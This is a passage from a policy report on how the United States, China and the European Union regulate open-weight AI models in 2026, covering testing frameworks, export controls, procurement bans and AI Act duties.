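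There is much less evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Britain's NCSC named cheap open models as one cause of the rise in attacks that autumn. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on break-ins at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. As with the British cases, nobody knows whether the attacker would have done as well with stolen access to a closed model.

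Timing probably matters more than openness itself. A software company that gets a capable model months before attackers do can find and fix faults first. When a similar open model arrives, attackers gain most against organisations that haven't installed the fixes. Defenders have had this lead so far largely because open models have trailed closed ones. A public release of the most capable model yet would give them no lead, because everyone would get the files on the same day.

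The House committees' chairmen argue that this lead is no longer safe. They cite an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release. That five-month gap is within the range Britain's AI Security Institute measured in July, so the lead had not shrunk much, although the models on both sides had become more dangerous.

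A lead of a few months would be less useful in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. The letter's analogy with open-source software fits biology poorly, because protecting a population takes much longer than patching software.

Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing could show what a model can do, but it could not show how quickly hospitals install security updates or how many criminals would use the model, and who gains depends on those facts too.

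### Commercial interests

Most of the letter's signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia supplies chips to nearly everyone who runs open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Coinbase and DoorDash had cut their costs with Chinese models and would have lost those savings under a ban. OpenAI and Google earn far more from closed models than from open ones, but they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

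Anthropic depends on selling access to closed models and had no open-weight business to protect. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors, so opposing a ban goes against its immediate interest. But it would also benefit from the measures it does support. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the same competitors, and mandatory testing would be easier for a company that already has a large safety staff. These interests don't make Amodei's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in the outcome.

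The lobbying probably did not always match the public statements. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies press for a ban on open models every three to five months. The source named no company in Uren's account, so the claim can't be used to contradict Anthropic's denial.

### The testing framework of 4 August

Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that on 3 August the administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 August, officials showed developers the framework for reviewing models but did not publish it, so outsiders know it only through people who attended the briefings.

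Under the framework, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Officials did not clearly define the last two terms. A participating company submits its model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, the company stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review work and encouraged companies to submit versions as close to final as possible.

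Open models fall outside the definition. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption.

The exclusion of open-weight models from the White House's AI testing framework may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering including these models. There is no public sign that they have done so, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed in September that the text was still secret, so officials could have changed it without an announcement. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that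 developers of open models had also largely missed the August preview.

One argument for the exemption is that most of the world will build on somebody's open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, and argues that restricting American releases would send more users to them. Voluntary review would also have done little about K3. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, whose developers do not need Washington's goodwill. Government testers can examine such a model even if its developer has not joined a scheme, as the British and American institutes did with K3.

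The framework's exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. If reviewers miss a fault in a closed model, its developer can withdraw the model or add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so reviewing it beforehand matters more. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

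### Procurement, sanctions and Congress by December

The Department of Homeland Security issued an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 24 July, the day of the industry letter, but disclosed it only in October. The order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement and requires agencies to remove its products from their systems, according to Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The department acted under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

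Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A contractor that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights and runs them in Virginia therefore can't sell the result to a civilian agency. Most of the department's reasons don't apply to that contractor, because they concern servers in China, personal data collected when people open accounts, and prompts typed into DeepSeek's own applications. Only the warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to weights on an American machine.

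Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors and the public could read the order. The order does not cover national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems.

Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the order to influence software firms and cloud providers anyway. A software company with both government and private customers would probably rather drop DeepSeek than maintain two versions of its product. It could switch to Kimi or Qwen, because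 the order names only DeepSeek.

The other measures had advanced much less.

| Measure | What it would do | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Restrict exports to Moonshot and others | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Financial sanctions | Penalise companies for covert distillation | Threatened in July |
| Liability for hosts | Make American hosts answer for breaches of Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
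| Security advisory | Discourage use of Chinese models | An advisory came out in September, but about distillation |
| Procurement limits | Keep Chinese models out of government systems | In force for DeepSeek |
| Testing before release | Find dangerous abilities | Voluntary; open models exempt in August |

A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The bill targets how a developer obtained its training material, so it would not apply to a Chinese company that published weights without distilling American models.

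The House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent company. They found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and quality customers wanted. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which Chinese models are in use. They also recommend penalising "illicit extraction", which suggests that the threats made in July had so far had little effect.

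The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They are right that a renamed, retrained model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. But a model is often easier to replace, and AI Singapore has changed its base model repeatedly. The comparison fits better where a firm depends on a developer's later models and on its licence terms, which the committees note have become stricter.

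The White House has done more to warn about Chinese open-weight models than to build an American alternative. Its August strategy for national security technology names 15 critical areas, but *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights in its 24 pages. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these commitments is specifically about publishing weights. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six, which include Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors might therefore look at how Meta and Nvidia decide what to publish, even though the testing framework does not cover their open models.

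### What the exemption does to a developer's choice

A developer that keeps a frontier model closed may lose a month of sales to the federal review, while one that publishes the weights can release at once. Suppose a finished model stays competitive for T months. If it is closed, it earns v a month but misses the first month. If it is open, it earns w a month, from hosting or chips for example. Publishing pays better when

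w × T > v × (T − 1), or w/v > 1 − 1/T.

To justify an open release, a model that stays competitive for four months would have to earn at least 75 per cent as much open as closed, and one that stays competitive for a year at least 92 per cent. Without the review, both figures would be 100 per cent. The exemption therefore changes the decision only for a developer that expects to earn nearly as much from an open release as from a closed one.

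That rules out Anthropic, whose income comes from selling access to its models. Nvidia already had good reasons to publish its models. Meta is a more likely candidate because it sells access to its models but can also afford to give them away. Even so, the dates aren't evidence that the exemption caused the American releases that followed. Amazon had begun work on Ergo by the start of the year and said it was responding to customers' requests. Meta had said in April that it hoped to release later versions of Muse Spark openly.

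The review may delay a release by less than a month, since a company can run its own final tests at the same time. Besides causing lost sales, the review may slow a developer's own work, because engineers who rely on its newest model to write code would have limited access to it for 30 days. The framework is voluntary, but few companies would happily refuse after seeing the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

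A company can also submit its flagship for review and publish a smaller or older model without review. Alibaba and Meta had divided their releases in much the same way for commercial reasons, and the exemption gives other American developers another reason to do so. The exemption is a weaker reason to publish a flagship, particularly one still in training, because officials may have extended the review to open models by the time it is ready.

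## China's draft export controls on AI models

Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best AI models while American officials were discussing how to discourage firms from using Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had been holding talks with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, for about a month. Two of the three unnamed sources said the talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. One added that officials had discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The scope of the limits was undecided, and they might apply only to future models.

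Two weeks later, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3 benchmark* (Yang, 2026) reported that the measures could appear in the next revision of China's export control catalogue. Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3 without being stopped, before the draft revision came out on 16 October.

### Why Beijing supported open releases

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks in late 2022 after which open weights became central to Chinese AI. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The shortage of chips still explains much of the policy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing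 power. A developer that publishes its weights needs fewer chips, because foreign users can run the model on their own, and outsiders also improve the model for free.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can adapt their products to a published model without the developer's help. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that eight of them had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. Sharma expects popular Chinese models to draw some customers towards Chinese hardware eventually, but concedes that moving such a model to American chips still takes only days.

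The developers had their own commercial reasons for publishing model weights. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

Beijing also hopes for diplomatic influence. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries adopting Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. Singapore's experience lends little support to this argument, since its national programme started building on Nvidia's Nemotron within a year of adopting Qwen.

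### Why it now wants a say

Like everyone else, Chinese officials cannot recall model weights once they are published. At a roundtable held by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, but they would have to submit frontier technology to a security review and export controls. In principle, they would not publish anything that bears on national security.

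Two developments made the matter more urgent. One was Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials were deeply worried Washington might use against Chinese interests, according to Reuters' sources. A Chinese model of similar ability would help China defend itself, but if its developer published the weights, everyone else would have it too. The other was Meta's deal to buy Manus for about $2 billion. Manus, a start-up, had built an AI agent in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. China ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, 荣 (2026) credits the case with pushing the new controls forward. The deal didn't involve published weights, which may be why the draft focuses so heavily on who owns a technology.

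In a July speech, President Xi Jinping asked for both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

### The draft of 16 October

The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), issued the draft jointly with the science ministry as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, but they may freely export anything not in the catalogue if they register the contract (商务部, 2025).

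The public had until 15 November to comment, but a temporary registration rule took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register before it exports any listed technology, and the rule also covers exports that have already begun. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses a technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, so a cautious firm will probably register when in doubt.

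*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻, gives the Commerce Ministry's answers on which kinds of foreign access will count as exports. The table combines these answers with the announcement. A "restricted model" is one that meets any of the thresholds below.

| What the foreign customer gets | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Any model through an API, website, app or online software | Not covered |
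| A lightweight version running on the customer's own device | Not covered |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| A restricted model that the developer newly publishes | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| An unpublished restricted model on the customer's own servers | Licence needed |
| A model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

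The ministry says a company with an automatic licence can export almost as soon as it reports. So under the draft, a Chinese developer could release a restricted model to the whole world more easily than it could sell a private copy to one foreign ministry.

Granting licences on the spot for published models is odd given that one of the ministry's stated aims is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Criminals as well as governments can get a published model, and an immediate licence leaves no time to test it. The draft does ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and it restricts AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Good general-purpose coding models can do both to some extent, but it is unclear from the ministry's answers whether these rules would cover them.

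### The thresholds applied to Kimi K3

According to 荣, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities rank in the global top ten.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent over the second limit. It would probably meet the third as well, since it is in the top three of three independent rankings. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 also have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the top ten.

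The computing threshold is much harder to reach. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters on each token, so by the six-operations rule its pretraining would reach 10²⁶ operations only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 175 trillion. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but a mixture-of-experts model will usually cross the parameter limit long before the computing one. K3 is very likely in the same position.

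The ranking condition is the least predictable. The draft does not name the ranking that officials would use, and rankings often disagree. A model could also be in the top ten when its developer signs a contract and out of it a few months later.

The draft controls would not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, because they exclude technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release. 荣 expects the published versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all to be exempt for this reason. The exemption presumably doesn't cover features that Alibaba offers only in its hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, such as the ability to read images. For K3, the thresholds are mainly useful for judging how the rules would treat a successor of the same size.

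Separate rules on training data apply to models of any size. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's core data and restrict exports of those trained on its important data, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, core data bears on national security, the foundations of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower category, which ministries and regions list in detail.

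Most national projects use models far too small to reach the numerical thresholds. The largest Qwen models that AI Singapore adapted had 27 and 32 billion parameters, so if a later model of that kind were restricted, it would most likely be under the data rules. A foreign government could not predict such a restriction, because Chinese developers seldom publish their training data.

### Registrations and releases since the draft

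On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives an English translation in which the companies obtained "rights" to publish and license their models. The Chinese text says only that they registered and then completed the open-source release and overseas licensing. This shows that the procedure can be quick, but not that officials examined the models and approved them.

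MiniMax's registration covers both recently released and unreleased models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Registering published models looks unnecessary, given the exemption for public technology. MiniMax may have registered them as a precaution, or its foreign contracts may include more than the published files. Its registration of unreleased models is more significant, because it gives the ministry notice of a model before anyone can download it.

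Other developers kept releasing weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public around the time of the draft. Moonshot released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights the day after the comment period ended, but it had kept earlier Max models closed long before the draft. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue, so the temporary registration rule was presumably still in force.

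### What a foreign adopter keeps and what it may lose

The draft does not apply to Chinese weights that a ministry or firm already holds, or to anything it has trained from them. Sharma argues that these users depend on China for "the next release they don't have", and that this dependence is still small for a country that can switch to an American model and redo its fine-tuning within a few months. It grows as more of the country's engineers, tools and fine-tuned models are tied to one Chinese model family.

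An adopter's potential loss therefore depends on what it builds. Singapore could manage for years with mid-sized models, which the draft would mostly not restrict. A company that needs the newest flagship, as Cursor did when it chose Kimi K2.5, has more to lose. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, advised developers to stop assuming that every future Chinese release would be open, and that advice still seems right.

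The draft would make it easier for foreigners to rent access to models whose weights aren't public than to obtain copies of them. Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, would be restricted. A foreign bank could use it through Alibaba's API without any export paperwork, but Alibaba would need a licence to give the bank a private copy for its own data centre. Alibaba would rather sell access, so it might not apply. The bank would then have to rely on rented access, which open weights were supposed to let it avoid. The distinction makes sense from Beijing's point of view because it can later order a company to stop serving foreigners, much as Washington did with Anthropic in June, but it can't recall weights that have already been exported.

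Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization may be treated more favourably than other countries. The ministry promises them "more convenience and support" for technology exports that help them build up their AI capacity. This preference helps members only with models that are not public, since anyone can download the others. If Beijing comes to value being able to offer it, it will have a diplomatic reason to supply models privately rather than publish them.

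### Whether China is closing its models

The argument that China is closing its models relies mostly on what officials and scholars discussed before October. The July talks covered open models, and Chen's proposal would keep the most sensitive technology in China. Officials could also easily turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one by no longer granting it automatically. By then, developers would be used to registering, and the ministry would know about upcoming models.

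The October text and the releases since then suggest that China is not ending open releases. The ministry exempted what was already public, promised near-immediate licences for new open releases, and cleared two leading developers within a week. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can. This fits the evidence better, though the power is not entirely new. As Webster points out, the Chinese government could always have stopped a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. The draft adds advance notice, published criteria and a routine procedure, which make it easier to intervene in a single release without a public crackdown.

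Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would prompt such a step, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems more likely to. Even then, officials might require safer training data or stronger refusals and still allow publication. They may also feel they have time, since American developers will probably encounter new dangers first.

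The shortage of chips is a strong reason for Beijing to keep licensing open releases. Selling access abroad takes computing power that Chinese developers lack, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). On 19 November the US Commerce Department worsened the shortage with a rule that requires data centres outside China to get a licence before renting a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. With fewer chips to serve foreign customers, Chinese developers have more reason to let those customers run the models themselves. The developers also have fewer chips for training, so foreign adopters may wait longer for the next Chinese flagship model, whatever Beijing puts in its final catalogue.

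## The European Union's rules for those who release and those who fine-tune

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places legal duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. By contrast, the American testing framework is voluntary, and China's draft controls apply only to exports. Developers who publish weights under a sufficiently open licence are exempt from some of the Act's duties, and nearly all fine-tuners have none.

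### What a provider must do

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At six operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model exceeds that threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

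The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. When a developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, the developer, not Hugging Face, is therefore the provider. Using a model internally can also count as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

The table combines the Act's rules with the summary in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

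| Duty | Closed model or restricted licence | Free and open-source release | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the Union, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
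| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Open releases are exempt from the documentation duties because anyone can already examine the weights, the architecture and the instructions for use. But these don't show what text the developer trained on or whether its owners had objected, so the two duties about training data still apply. The developer's copyright policy must respect owners' opt-outs. The Swiss team that built Apertus to meet such requirements did respect them. The Act also requires the summary of training data to be "sufficiently detailed", and the very short document on training data that came with Inkling might not meet that standard.

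### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as risk from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the whole Union. It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is not dangerous, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

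An open licence does not exempt these models from any duty. Publishing the weights makes a model more transparent but does not reduce the harm the model could do.

Inkling has a permissive licence, but its estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations put it just over the threshold. Apertus 70B is below it, at 6.7 × 10²⁴. The larger gpt-oss model is probably below it too, since its chip-hours suggest about 3 × 10²⁴. If that estimate is right, the Act did not automatically require OpenAI to test how dangerous a malicious fine-tuner could make the model.

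Some duties are also hard to apply to open weights. A developer can protect weights from theft only until it publishes them, and afterwards it can't see most of what users do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for showing compliance, takes account of these limits. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users. Meta has refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it still has to comply with the Act by other means.

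### Which licences count as open

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The European Commission allows licences to require that users credit the developer or that any redistribution be under similar terms. Licences may also include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The Commission does not accept bans on commercial use, special licences for particular uses, or extra conditions for products with more than a certain number of users.

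Llama fails this test because its user limit for very large companies is almost identical to one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The next table applies the same criteria to other releases. The Commission has not published rulings on those releases, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Release | Relevant term | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Inkling, Qwen4-35B-A3B | Permissive licence | Yes, though Inkling loses the exemption through its training computation |
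| Kimi K2.5 | Very successful products must display its name | Unclear, because this is a form of credit but depends on scale |
| Kimi K3 | Model hosts above a revenue limit need a separate agreement | No |
| Ergo | Model hosts above a revenue limit need a separate contract | No |

Developers may still sell optional services alongside an open model, so Thinking Machines can charge for fine-tuning on Tinker and Nvidia can charge for technical support. They may not make customers buy support to get access to the model, or offer it only on a website that charges or shows advertisements.

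As a side effect of the exemption, a European firm that builds a product on a fully open model is not entitled to documentation of where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, although it will have the public summary. A firm building on a model with a restricted licence is entitled to that documentation but may have to wait for it, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including every Llama model.

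### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

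If a ministry continues the pretraining on 100 billion tokens of its own language, it adds

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²² operations,

or 0.7 per cent of the original. To pass a third, it would need 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 trillion tokens. At the South Korean price for chip time, the ministry's run would cost about $200,000 and a run at the threshold about $10 million.

The number of parameters cancels out, so full retraining passes the threshold when the new text exceeds a third of the original text. The figure rises to half with low-rank adapters, which skip two of the six operations. AI Singapore further trained Qwen3-32B on 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba had used.

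Cursor is the clear exception among the firms and governments that have published figures. It estimates that it used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as went into Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in Europe, it is probably a provider, unless it can show that a model trained for coding is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

#### When the original computation is unknown

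If the fine-tuner neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For most models this is therefore 3.3 × 10²², and the ministry's 4.2 × 10²² exceeds it. The same 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after 79 billion new tokens instead of 5 trillion.

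The fixed limit undermines the Commission's reason for using a proportion, which was to treat large and small models equally. Under the limit, a fine-tuner can train an 8-billion-parameter model on 690 billion new tokens before becoming a provider, almost nine times as many as with the larger model. A ministry can avoid the problem by choosing a model whose developer has disclosed the number of training tokens, or enough about the hardware to estimate the training computation.

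#### What the new provider owes

A fine-tuner who passes the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the fine-tuner also has to assess and reduce its risks.

A European company can also become a provider without training anything. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the Union from its market and the company still builds the model into a product sold there, the company is treated as the model's provider. It would then have to answer for training it knows little about.

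An organisation that is exempt from the Act's duties for models can still have duties for finished systems. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a small model to help triage patients may have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

Those high-risk rules are the main part of the Act that lawmakers delayed in 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, lists eleven changes made by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July. The rules for uses such as recruitment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force and remain so. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's text, shows that the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵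 threshold did not change.

The one-third rule appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the July 2025 threshold, so the dates look like a mistake rather than a sign of a revision.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has few people to do this, with 36 in the evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October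 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

This slow start was partly deliberate. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for when these fail. With open weights, however, the most important discussions have to happen before release, because an order to withdraw a model can't remove the copies people already have.

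### Open models in Europe's plans for sovereignty

The Union also wants to depend less on foreign technology. The Centre for Future Generations describes several programmes that could produce or support European models. InvestAI aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment, a network of 19 "AI Factories" offers computing power, the OpenEuroLLM consortium is building multilingual models, and a Frontier AI Initiative is to develop advanced ones. Europe has only 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States.

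European governments and public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. In its submission on the Commission's strategy for open digital technology, the think tank argues that these buyers should favour European open-weight developers, such as Mistral, in cybersecurity, public services and research. They should also ask suppliers for published safety tests and a way to switch away from them. The think tank opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better and a poor public service would discredit the policy.

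This is advice to the Commission, not Union law. The €2 trillion also covers purchases such as roads and hospital beds, so the sum available for AI models must be far smaller. Still, procurement could favour European developers, which the AI Act's exemption can't do. The exemption depends on the licence and not on the developer's nationality, so it helps Alibaba's permissively licensed models as much as a European competitor's. The think tank warns that relying on Chinese models would only replace one dependency with another.

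### Too much regulation or too little

Some critics think the rules discourage the open releases that Europe needs. HackerNoon's opinion piece *EU doubles down on AI red tape* mocks the number of conditions attached to the exemption. This complaint is weak for most developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified 201 models above 10²³ operations and 126 more that might be. By comparison, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. An open developer whose model falls between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations mainly has to respect copyright and summarise its training data, which buyers such as the canton of Ticino want to know about anyway.

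Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers protect themselves with audit rights, indemnities and limits on fine-tuning, but warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source releases. A developer that uses them to control what fine-tuners do could therefore lose the open-source exemption.

The complaint is stronger for the most capable models. If the Frontier AI Initiative produces an open model that can compete with Kimi or Claude, its training will probably exceed 10²⁵ operations, which would subject its developer to every duty in the Act. Testing such a model costs little compared with training it, and there is good reason to insist on the tests because a release is permanent.

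Other critics object that the one-third rule ignores small but dangerous changes. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. A run of about that size might be enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, considered measuring behaviour directly. Their preferred method scores the original and modified models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences,

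d = Σ |C_original,i − C_modified,i|,

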